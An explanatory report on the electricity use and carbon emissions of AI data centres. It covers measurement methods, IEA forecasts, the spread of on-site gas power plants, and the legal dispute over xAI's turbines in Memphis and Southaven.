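# The emissions of AI data centres and what their gas and diesel power means for climate goals

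## What counts as a data centre's emissions, and how are they measured?

An AI data centre is a building or campus of servers that a company uses mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. The servers and the pumps, fans and chillers that cool them run on electricity, so most of the greenhouse gas attributed to a site comes from the power plants that supply it. For most sites, those plants are on the public grid. But many developers cannot get a grid connection soon enough and build gas plants beside the servers, and nearly all sites keep diesel generators for power cuts. People disagree about how much these emissions matter for the climate, partly because they are measuring different things.

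The International Energy Agency (IEA) overview *Artificial intelligence* puts a traditional data centre at 10 to 25 megawatts. The biggest AI sites, which belong mostly to "hyperscalers" such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, can exceed 100 megawatts, about what 100,000 households use. All data centres together used roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025.

### Power and energy

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, and is the amount a 1 MW load uses in one hour. News reports usually give a data centre's size in megawatts, but its emissions depend on how many megawatt-hours it uses. A site that draws its full 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 876,000 MWh, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

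The 876 GWh figure is a ceiling, and real sites use less. A customer's load factor, its average demand divided by its peak, measures how steadily it uses power. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study that a data centre developer paid for, gives load factors of 80 to 90% for data centres and 30 to 40% for homes. But a site's peak may be well below its announced capacity. According to a report that Energy Central summarised in *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates*, a site with a 90% load factor might run at only about 72% of its true capacity, because halls fill slowly, designers leave spare room and hardware fails. At 72%, the example site would use about 631 GWh.

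AI data centres' power demand changes little over a day. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, studied 185 days of job records from an Alibaba fleet of 155,410 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The fleet drew about 56 MW on average, and the day's highest and lowest hours differed by about 6% of that. Li estimated power from the job records, not meter readings, so the 56 MW average is less certain than the small daily variation. Demand stays steady because the operator assigns nearly every chip to some job around the clock, and a chip waiting for work still draws a good deal of power. Simulated loads in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) were also steady, with a load factor (average power as a share of peak power) of 98.7% for training and 92.3% for inference, the work of answering users' requests. Li's fleet had a load factor of only 82% over the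 full six months, largely because it grew by 39% in that time, which left demand in the early weeks far below the late peak.

Within seconds, demand can behave quite differently. Training a large model uses tens of thousands of GPUs on one job, and they compute, pause to exchange results and start again in unison. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EasyRider* that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The drop takes milliseconds and recurs every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of unrelated tasks whose ups and downs cancel out. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Barrier to Bridge* that a training campus lacks this smoothing, so its demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts.

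Grid companies have already seen this effect. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, recorded a pulse about every two and a half seconds (0.4 cycles per second) and at first mistook it for a stability problem on the grid, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). On 4 May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, sent utilities an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that most had no adequate procedures for such loads.

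Swings in a training job's power use barely change the year's total energy, so they have little effect on the emissions total, but they do limit the choice of equipment. According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW per minute, which is far too slow to follow a training job. A site that makes its own power therefore needs batteries or some other buffer.

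### Where the electricity comes from

Most data centres buy their electricity from the grid, so their emissions depend on the mix of power plants on that grid. Others have on-site, or behind-the-meter, power from a plant at the data centre that supplies it directly, usually all year round. Such a plant could in principle be solar or nuclear. But renewables have played an "extremely limited role" on site, BloombergNEF wrote in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), and developers have planned gas plants that emit more per unit of electricity than the grids around them.

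The remaining source is the backup generator, an engine that powers the data centre when the normal supply fails. Batteries supply power until it starts. Diesel has long been the standard fuel because the engines are a mature technology and start fast, and the fuel stores a lot of energy in little space, as Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) explain in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*.

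On-site gas turbines run for far longer than backup diesel engines. If gas turbines power the 100 MW site all year, they generate up to 876,000 MWh. If diesel engines carry its full load for, say, 20 hours, they generate 2,000 MWh, less than a quarter of one per cent as much. The diesel engines would therefore emit less over the year even if diesel were much dirtier per MWh.

### From electricity to carbon dioxide

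The basic sum is short:

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas that a plant or grid emits per unit of electricity, in kilograms per megawatt-hour or, equivalently, grams per kilowatt-hour. On a grid at 400 kg per MWh, the 100 MW site's 876,000 MWh a year cause about 350,000 tonnes of emissions. That intensity is realistic, since Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, give 369 for the United States as a whole, and Huang and colleagues put the world average at roughly 460 to 480.

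Some intensity figures count only carbon dioxide, while others use carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a stated period. The choice matters for gas power because some methane escapes unburned.

Emissions figures also use different units of weight. A tonne, or metric ton, is 1,000 kg, but US air permits use the short ton of 2,000 pounds, about 907 kg. The example site's 350,000 tonnes are 386,000 short tons, so comparing a US permit figure with a European one without converting gives an error of about 10%. Guidi and colleagues report that large US data centres emitted more than 52 million "tons" in a year, but their summary doesn't define the word. If they meant short tons, the total is about 47 million tonnes, and the difference equals the yearly emissions of about 14 sites like the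 example.

### Average and marginal emissions

The formula does not specify which carbon intensity to use. A hypothetical grid needs 10,000 MW at every hour. Nuclear, wind and solar plants supply 6,000 MW, which is all they can make. Gas plants that emit 500 kg per MWh supply the other 4,000 MW. Dividing the gas plants' emissions by the grid's total output gives an average intensity of 200 kg per MWh.

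When the 100 MW data centre connects, the nuclear, wind and solar plants are already producing all they can, so the gas plants raise their output by 100 MW. Each megawatt-hour the data centre uses therefore adds 500 kg of emissions, which is the marginal intensity. Over a year, the average method assigns the site about 175,000 tonnes and the marginal method 438,000. The grid's average intensity rises only from 200 to 203 kg per megawatt-hour.

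Both figures are valid. The average method divides a grid's total emissions among its customers, while the marginal method estimates how much the data centre changed emissions. The marginal figure is usually more relevant to whether data centres set back climate goals, but it isn't always higher. If a grid gets 60% of its power from coal at 900 kg per MWh and the rest from gas at 500, and meets extra demand with gas, the average is 740 and the marginal figure is 500.

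Real grids vary just as widely. Huang and colleagues give marginal intensities of 400 to 600 kg per MWh where gas dominates and 700 to 900 or more where coal does. In their example, a 1 MW load at 90% use needs 21.6 MWh a day, which causes about 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide with coal at the margin, about 11 with gas, and about 2 on a grid where renewables meet most of the extra demand. Within one region, marginal intensity can vary by a factor of two to four between seasons or between neighbouring hours.

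Marginal emissions cannot be measured directly. Analysts have to infer which plant would have run less without the data centre, and they can rarely confirm this from operational data. The comparison also assumes that the grid's power plants stay the same. This is reasonable over a month but wrong over a decade, because a large, lasting load leads companies to build new plants or keep old ones open. The long-run marginal emissions are those of the plants they build or keep, which are close to zero for a new wind farm and large for a coal plant kept open ten more years. Long-run estimates therefore depend on a forecast of investment, and they disagree far more than short-run ones do.

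### Whose emissions are they?

Companies report their emissions under the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose Corporate Standard dates from 2004. The rules sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company's own equipment emits. Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that it buys and consumes. Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain, such as making chips and concrete.

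If a company owns the 100 MW site on the invented grid, the emissions from its diesel generators are Scope 1, those from its 876,000 MWh of grid power are Scope 2, and those from the manufacture of its servers are Scope 3. If the company leaves the grid and burns gas in its own turbines, the emissions from its electricity move to Scope 1. If another firm owns the turbines and sells it the power, they stay in Scope 2. A landlord who buys power and resells it to a tenant counts the emissions in Scope 3, as Deloitte notes in *Process for Calculating GHG Emissions*. A fall in one scope may therefore reflect only a change in how emissions are classified.

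Since 2015, the GHG Protocol has required companies to report Scope 2 emissions using two methods. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the location-based method as using the average emissions intensity of the grids where the company operates, and the market-based method as reflecting the company's own purchase decisions. Suppose the company signs a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a plant's output, with a wind farm in another state that generates 876,000 MWh a year. The company's location-based emissions are 175,000 tonnes, but its market-based emissions are zero, even though the gas plants near the site burn as much gas as before.

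The gap is also wide in practice. Huang and colleagues cite Meta's 2025 sustainability report, in which the location-based figure can be nearly twice the figure that credits the company's clean energy purchases. In *Energy supply for AI*, the IEA estimates data centres' emissions from the fuel mix that the sites physically consume, regardless of these purchases.

Critics of the market-based method object mostly to timing and place. Companies match purchases to consumption over a whole year, so they can count midday solar power from one region against night-time gas power in another. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the GHG Protocol consulted on a stricter rule that would require large companies to match hour by hour and buy power that could plausibly reach them. Supporters thought this would tie companies' claims to when and where they use electricity. Opponents said the method is meant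 to record what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to the power the company uses. They also feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power. Trellis reported in *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. In July 2026, the Protocol's board sent the proposal back for more work.

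Hourly matching would not have made either method a measure of marginal emissions, because both divide up existing emissions. Whether the wind farm helped the climate depends on additionality, meaning whether anyone would have built it without this buyer.

### Which climate goal?

Some companies set their own climate goals, choosing the year and the scopes, and often rely on the market-based figure. Amazon aims for net zero by 2040, meaning it would remove or offset whatever it still emits. Holder (2026) reported in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* that the company's emissions rose nonetheless.

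Other climate goals are set in law. British law requires the country to reach net zero by 2050, and Virginia law requires the state's power sector to decarbonise. These laws generally cover emissions within a territory, so a contract for wind power in another country does not help to meet them. The global goal is a limit on temperature. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. For that goal, a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same wherever it is emitted.

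The same site can have different emissions on each measure. The company with the wind contract reports zero, while gas plants in the state that hosts the site emit 438,000 tonnes more a year. The global effect depends on whether the contract got the wind farm built. If it did, and the wind power displaces coal power that emits 900 kg per MWh on another grid, it saves about 788,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the gas plants add. If the wind farm would have been built anyway, the contract offsets none of the 438,000 tonnes.

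## How much electricity do AI data centres use, and how much carbon dioxide does it cause?

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). That is about as much as 550 sites of 100 MW would use running at full power all year. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030.

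Global electricity use grew by only 3% in 2025, to 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centres used about 1.7% of the total, and the IEA expects their share to reach about 3% in 2030. Among data centres, growth is fastest at those the IEA calls AI-focused, which hold large numbers of specialised AI servers. Their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh.

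### How analysts make the estimates

Nobody collects meter readings from every data centre in the world, so analysts estimate the total from the equipment inside. The IEA starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship, above all those with accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). For each type of server it then estimates the average power:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

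Utilisation is the share of the server's computing capacity in use. The agency multiplies the result by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Cooling accounts for most of the difference between the two.

A hypothetical server draws 10 kW at most and 3 kW when idle. At 50% utilisation it averages 6.5 kW. With a PUE of 1.2, the site draws 7.8 kW to run it, or 68 MWh a year. At 80% utilisation the figure rises by a third, to 90 MWh. Companies rarely publish utilisation, so an analyst can count every chip correctly and still get the total wrong by a wide margin.

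The IEA puts the world's average PUE at 1.38 in 2025, ranging from 1.13 at the largest operators' sites to 1.89 at sites that ordinary businesses run for themselves. On these figures, computing equipment used 352 of the 485 TWh, and cooling and other overhead used the other 133. Some inputs are guesses from indirect evidence. For example, the agency worked out Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures.

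Estimates based on announced capacity would be much less accurate. Data centres had about 114 gigawatts (GW) of installed capacity in 2025, which would use 1,000 TWh a year at full power, but they used less than half of that. Many announced sites will never open. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centres, more than the province's peak demand.

### Why the estimates differ

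Estimates differ even for past years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in 2024 that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. The IEA's estimate for the same year is 154 TWh.

The laboratory's range for 2028 is 325 to 580 TWh, depending on how many chips manufacturers ship and how operators run and cool them. The IEA's newer figures for the United States are 224 TWh in 2025 and 426 TWh in 2030. Steady growth between those years would put 2028 at about 330 TWh, near the bottom of the laboratory's range.

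The IEA also has a range of its own, from four cases that it modelled for the world:

| IEA case | Main assumption | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Central projection | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, and supply shortages ease | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services, leaner models and chips | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, local delays | 833 | 942 |

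The IEA's cases for 2030 are close together because shortages limit how fast anyone can build data centres. AI chips need a special kind of memory that the agency expects to stay scarce until at least late 2027. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten. In 2025, the IEA's Lift-Off Case had demand tripling to about 1,250 TWh by 2030. The agency has since cut that figure by a fifth and left the Base Case almost unchanged.

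The 175 TWh spread between the IEA's four cases for 2030 probably understates the uncertainty. All four use the same model and the same estimate of current electricity use, and the American figures for 2023 show that such an estimate can be off by more than a tenth. The IEA treats its 2035 numbers as exploratory.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, estimated company by company that six large technology firms used 118 TWh in 2024 and will use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030, or 2.0 to 2.5 times as much. The IEA projects that electricity use at the largest operators' sites will grow 2.3-fold over the same years. This similarity gives the estimate only limited support, because Chen and colleagues assumed the growth rates that produce their range and used language models to extract the firms' building plans from company reports,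 policy documents and news.

### How much of the total is AI?

The split between AI and other computing can be roughly estimated from the IEA's totals. If AI-focused sites use 465 TWh in 2030, other data centres would use about 480 TWh. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides for the agency, says conventional sites' electricity use will grow 40% from 2025 to 2030, which means they used about 340 TWh in 2025. AI-focused sites therefore used about 140 TWh that year, a little under 30% of the total. Their share would reach about half by 2030, and they would account for roughly 70% of the growth in data centres' electricity use over those five years.

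This split is by type of building, though, not by the work done inside. Conventional data centres also run AI models, and AI-focused sites also have ordinary servers and storage. Some accelerators do scientific computing unrelated to AI, and many future sites will mix both kinds of equipment. Companies don't publish how much of their electricity goes to AI, so 30% could be too high or too low. The total of 485 TWh is more certain than any figure for AI alone.

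### Less energy per task, more electricity in total

AI companies have greatly reduced the energy each task uses. Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), after a 33-fold fall in twelve months. OpenAI gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Most of Google's reduction came from software, such as models that need less computing for the same answer and systems that process many users' requests together. Better chips explain only a small part, because the leading AI processors do about 30 to 40% more computing per watt each year.

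The IEA estimated that 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of the electricity data centres use. Short text answers therefore can't account for the electricity AI sites already use, let alone the planned growth.

People are giving AI tasks that need much more electricity. An AI agent breaks a job into steps, uses other software, checks the results and tries again, and each step is a new request to the model. For one mid-sized open model, the IEA estimated that the GPUs use about 0.05 Wh for a plain text answer. When the same model works as an agent, reasoning at length and making four to six requests, they use about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much. A billion such tasks a day would need 18 TWh a year, five times as much as the 10 billion queries. The IEA gives its agent figures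 only as orders of magnitude, and an agent that works for hours makes many more than six requests.

Agents also remove a limit on demand, because they can work with nobody watching. A person who chats with a model has to read the answers, and Kauf notes that today's data centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Lower costs also raise demand, since people use more of a service when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving.

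The IEA says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tenfold fall applied to everything those data centres do, they did about 15 times as much work as the year before. The main AI companies reported only three times as many users. This estimate is rough, because the tenfold fall describes a fixed kind of task and some of the electricity went on training new models, but heavier use per person clearly contributed more to the growth than new users did.

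The evidence that agents in particular drive the growth is indirect, because no company has published how its electricity use divides between chat, agents, video and training. Kauf infers the growth of agents from how much companies are investing, which would make little sense if people wanted only short text answers. Investors can be wrong about demand, and the IEA's Headwinds Case covers that possibility.

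### Carbon dioxide now, in 2030 and in 2035

In its first large study of AI and energy, published in April 2025, the IEA estimated that data centres' electricity use caused 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) compared this with global emissions of 41.6 billion tonnes. The IEA expected data centres' emissions to peak at about 320 million tonnes in 2030 and fall slowly to 300 million in 2035. In April 2026 it raised the 2035 figure to about 350 million.

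| Year | CO2 from data centres' electricity | Share of power-sector CO2 | Share of all CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 180 million tonnes | about 1.3% | about 0.4% |
| 2030 | 320 million tonnes | about 2% | under 1% |
| 2035 | 350 million tonnes | about 2% | under 1% |

The 2035 share of power-sector emissions and the 2030 share of all emissions come from the IEA. The other shares are estimates that assume the world's emissions stay at today's level. The power-sector estimates are based on the world average of 460 to 480 kg per MWh from Huang and colleagues, which puts the sector's emissions at about 13 billion tonnes. If AI spreads faster than expected, data centres' emissions could reach 500 million tonnes in 2035, or 1.5% of all energy emissions, according to IEA slides (2025).

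Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use in these forecasts because the IEA expects grids to get cleaner. Dividing its emissions figures by its electricity figures gives about 430 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh in 2024, 340 in 2030 and 290 in 2035. At the 2024 rate, emissions in 2030 would be about 410 million tonnes instead of 320 million. At the IEA's rates, AI-focused sites would cause about 60 million tonnes now and 160 million in 2030 if they use the same mix of fuels as other data centres.

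The totals cover carbon dioxide from generating electricity, but not emissions from making chips and buildings or methane leaks from gas supply. They are also average emissions, and marginal emissions could be higher.

### The fuels behind the figures

The IEA estimated in a 2025 study that coal supplied about 30% of data centres' electricity, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear power 15%. It expected renewables to meet nearly half of the growth in their demand to 2030, and gas and coal together over 40%.

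By April 2026, the IEA's outlook had shifted towards gas. It now expects generation for data centres to double to over 1,000 TWh in 2030, an increase of about 500 TWh. Renewables would supply about 360 TWh, over 200 TWh more than today. Gas would more than double to about 340 TWh, partly from plants that developers build beside their servers, and nuclear power would rise from 75 to nearly 120 TWh. Renewables would therefore meet a little over 40% of the growth, nuclear power about 9%, and gas and coal about half. These shares come from rounded numbers, but the gas and coal share is a few percentage points higher than in the 2025 forecast.

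The IEA's figure that renewables meet 40% of the growth in data centres' electricity use is based on the mix of power that sites physically consume, not on how much wind and solar power technology companies build. Much of the rise in renewable power they use therefore comes from wind and solar farms that other buyers or governments would have paid for anyway. Without the data centres, some of that clean power could have replaced coal or gas.

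The mix of power sources also varies greatly by region. In the United States, gas supplies over 40% of data centres' electricity, and the 2025 study projected that by 2030 gas would supply an extra 130 TWh a year and renewables an extra 110 TWh. In China, coal supplies nearly 70%. In Europe, renewables and nuclear power should together supply 85% by 2030.

The carbon intensity of the electricity matters as much as the amount used. In 2024, data centres used 102 TWh in China and 183 TWh in the US. If Chinese coal plants emit about 900 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh, coal power alone caused about 64 million tonnes of the Chinese data centres' emissions. At the US average of 369 kg per MWh, American data centres caused about 68 million tonnes, from nearly twice as much electricity. Together, the two countries would account for almost three-quarters of the 180 million tonnes.

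### Small worldwide, large in a few places

Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and even in the IEA's fastest-growth case they would cause only about 1.5% of energy emissions in 2035. But their footprint is growing fast. They used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and accounted for about 8% of that year's growth in demand. In the United States, the IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030.

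A world average also obscures how unevenly the demand is spread. Countries with 60% of the world's population have only 9% of its data centre capacity, while the United States has about half. In the states, cities and regions where data centres cluster, they already use as much as 20 to 30% of all electricity, according to the IEA. Utilities decide region by region which power plants to build or keep open, so where data centres use a quarter of the power, their demand can determine whether a state or country meets its climate target.

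Chen and colleagues tried to measure this pressure by comparing their six firms' expected demand in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. They think a region that scores 0.25 or more may need new power lines or extra supply at peak times. Ireland scored close to 0.5, Oregon above 0.25 and Texas below 0.1. The index leaves out electricity that a region can import and the demand of all other data centre operators, so it works better as a ranking than as a forecast of shortages.

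About 65% of the data centre capacity under construction is in existing clusters, making them denser, and new clusters are forming. The IEA used satellite images to follow 21 very large AI sites in the United States, each designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW. Their combined capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW, and 19 of the 21 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many will use far more power than the nearby city.

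## Why are data centres building their own gas plants, and how many are running?

Several of the largest AI sites being built in the United States will run on their own gas plants, at least at first, because a grid connection can take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a February 2026 study by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had its first site in Memphis running about four months after the first mobile generators arrived.

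Waiting is expensive because a running AI data centre earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, according to Cleanview. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a gas plant for a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, which five or six months of that revenue would cover. The paper's own revenue figure is much higher, at up to $100 billion per gigawatt, but that is what an AI company might earn by selling its models' output. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing at two sites that have about 1.8 GW of power between them. That is closer to Cleanview's estimate, at roughly $8 billion a year per gigawatt if the deal covers both sites in full, and more if it covers only part.

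The efficient gas plants that utilities prefer would take almost as long to get as a grid connection. These combined-cycle plants use a gas turbine's hot exhaust to make steam and generate more electricity. They need large turbines, and manufacturers have sold out for years ahead. Holbrook and colleagues say the first free delivery slots are after 2030. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) reports 51 GW of gas turbine orders in 2025, the most since 66 GW in 2000, and another 18 GW in the first three months of 2026.

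Technology companies also face political pressure to supply their own power. In March 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary pledge under which they would build their own power plants or otherwise cover the cost of their electricity, so that households don't pay for it. Developers had started announcing on-site plants well before that, as Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues note in *The Power Behind AI*, a study for the campaign group Environmental Integrity Project.

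### What developers install instead

Developers who cannot get large turbines buy smaller ones that are available within months. Some are gas turbines on truck trailers. A common model produces about 16.5 MW, so a large site needs dozens. Others are aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. They produce 30 to 115 MW each and can reach full output in five to eight minutes. Google plans 930 MW of them at one campus in Texas. Operators usually run both types in simple cycle, which wastes the exhaust heat, so the plant burns more gas for each unit of electricity.

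Reciprocating engines, which use pistons to drive a generator, range from 0.5 to 20 MW. OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 of them, at 4.25 MW each. Utilities rarely buy these engines, so data centre developers face less competition for them. Holbrook and colleagues say this has shifted orders sharply from turbines towards engines. They also count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid data centre orders, up from 12 a year earlier.

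Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They still emit carbon dioxide, but they produce far less of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, so they can often avoid the strictest air permit reviews.

In the rush for power equipment, developers have also turned to unusual suppliers. One placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold such equipment, and another bought engines from a firm that usually supplies cruise ships.

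In February 2026 Cleanview could identify about 31 GW of equipment, and 23 GW of it, or 75%, ran on gas. Almost none of the developers planned to build renewables in the short term, though many mentioned them in press releases. In an updated edition, Thomas (*Bypassing the Grid*), Cleanview's chief executive, reports that Caterpillar, which makes both piston engines and small turbines, has the largest share of projects, at 33%. Bloom Energy, the main maker of fuel cells, has 14%.

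### Running without a grid

When one customer's demand changes suddenly on the public grid, many power plants share the effect. A data centre with no grid connection must absorb the rapid swings in demand from AI training with its own machines. Holbrook and colleagues report that the load at xAI's first site jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these twist a turbine's shaft back and forth and shorten its life. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries, which charge when the chips pause and discharge when they restart, so the turbines carry a steadier load.

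Batteries also reduce pollution by helping turbines avoid running at low output. The burners in modern turbines run cleanly only above about half of rated output, or about 35% with upgrades. Below that point, emissions of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and unburned gas rise steeply. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, says its data centre clients install on average 1 MW of batteries for every 2 MW of gas generation.

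An off-grid site also needs spare generators. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at 99.93%, which means about six hours a year without power. Engines and turbines break down and need servicing, so a plant with only enough capacity to meet demand would fail far more often than the grid. Reliable on-site supply takes 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so a 100 MW site would need 130 to 170 MW. Even if the site ran at full power all year, its generators would produce only 59 to 77% of their maximum output. The capacity developers announce therefore overstates how much electricity their plants will make.

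The extra equipment offsets some of the time saved. The IEA doubts that on-site power is necessarily faster for data centres at scale, given the turbine shortage, and says most data centre operators would still rather connect to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic, though they sell research on this market.

### How many plants have developers announced?

Published totals for gas plants in the United States differ widely. Cleanview's updated list has 59 data centres with about 90 GW of planned on-site power, up from 46 with 56 GW in February. Bird and colleagues counted 74 gas plants with 143 GW in July 2026. BloombergNEF's list had 99 plants with 126 GW in August (Day and Chediak, 2026, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*). Global Energy Monitor, a research group, has the broadest total, with almost 252 GW of gas power in development across the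 country. Most of it is from plants that would serve the grid as well as data centres.

| Source | Date | Number | Capacity | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Mid-2026 | 59 data centres | About 90 GW | Sites that plan their own power, mostly gas |
| Bird and colleagues | July 2026 | 74 plants | 143 GW | Gas plants mainly for data centres: 71 new, 3 expansions |
| Day and Chediak, from BloombergNEF | August 2026 | 99 plants | 126 GW | Proposed on-site gas plants in 22 states |
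| Holbrook and colleagues | September 2026 | Not given | 75 GW | Firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres |
| Global Energy Monitor | End of 2025 | Not given | Almost 252 GW | All US gas power in development |

BloombergNEF lists more plants than Bird and colleagues but less capacity, probably because a few very large proposals dominate the total from Bird's campaign group. The ten largest plants on the group's list account for 52% of the greenhouse gas that all 74 could emit. Bird and colleagues had to estimate emissions for seven of those ten because they had no permit documents. Including or excluding a few early-stage proposals, or changing their assumed size, can therefore move the total capacity by tens of gigawatts.

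The 75 GW of orders is firmer evidence because it excludes projects for which nobody has bought equipment. But buyers sometimes order turbines before they have a site, hoping to use or resell them later, and a generator on order may end up at a different project.

### How many are running?

Very few of the announced plants are running. Thomas found about 2 GW in operation in mid-2026, or 2.2% of the 90 GW. Another 1.2% was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% was announced or in early planning. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes four operating sites, which developers built in 18 months. xAI's two sites account for about three-quarters of the four sites' combined capacity.

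Cleanview's satellite images showed six more projects nearly complete, which would bring the total to about 3 GW by the end of 2026. The forecast for the end of 2027 is much less certain. The total could be as low as 5 GW if many projects are delayed, or reach 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule.

Holbrook and colleagues, whose count is the newest, also expect about 3 GW by the end of 2026. But they count the computing equipment powered on site, while Cleanview counts the output of the generators. With the IEA's 30 to 70% of spare capacity, 3 GW of computing equipment would need at least 4 to 5 GW of generators. The newer count therefore implies more generating capacity than Cleanview's, and Cleanview may have missed some sites.

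The IEA found through its own satellite tracking that about a fifth of on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. Cleanview's figures show a similar share, with four operating sites and six nearly finished ones making up 17% of its 59 projects. Only 3.4% of the capacity in Cleanview's figures is running or under construction, because the projects that have made progress are mostly much smaller than those still being planned.

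The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres in 2030, mostly in the United States. That would be a large increase from 3 GW, but at most a fifth of the capacity that Bird and colleagues list.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI started the trend in 2024, when it turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre named Colossus 1. Utilities had told the company that a connection would take years, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. At the peak, 35 turbines stood on the site. The county health department first said they needed no permits, then in July 2025 issued one for 15 of them.

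A second data centre, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border. Its power plant is across the border in Southaven, on the site of an old Duke Energy plant that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. That location puts the plant outside the county that had regulated Colossus 1 and in a state that let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without an air permit.

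The Southaven plant grew quickly. In a letter to Musk, Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, used court exhibits to trace how many turbines were there:

| Date | Turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 |
| 6 January 2026 | 27 |
| 9 May 2026 | 57 |
| June 2026 | 60 |

In August 2025, a consultant for xAI told the state that the company planned 16 turbines. By xAI's figures, the plant's turbines can generate at least 1,445 MW, which makes it one of the largest gas power stations in the country. Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

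The legal dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile. Mississippi decided that it was and exempted the turbines for a year. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency restated its position that even portable turbines are stationary sources of pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law. It wants the court to stop xAI from running turbines without permits and to fine the company for every day it broke the law, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. In May the NAACP asked for an immediate shutdown. xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

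In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the suit threatened AI innovation and national security because the armed forces use xAI's Grok model. Judge Debra Brown let the government join on 20 October but ruled that it could not end the case on its own, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. Ten days later she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Neither ruling shuts down the turbines or decides whether xAI broke the law.

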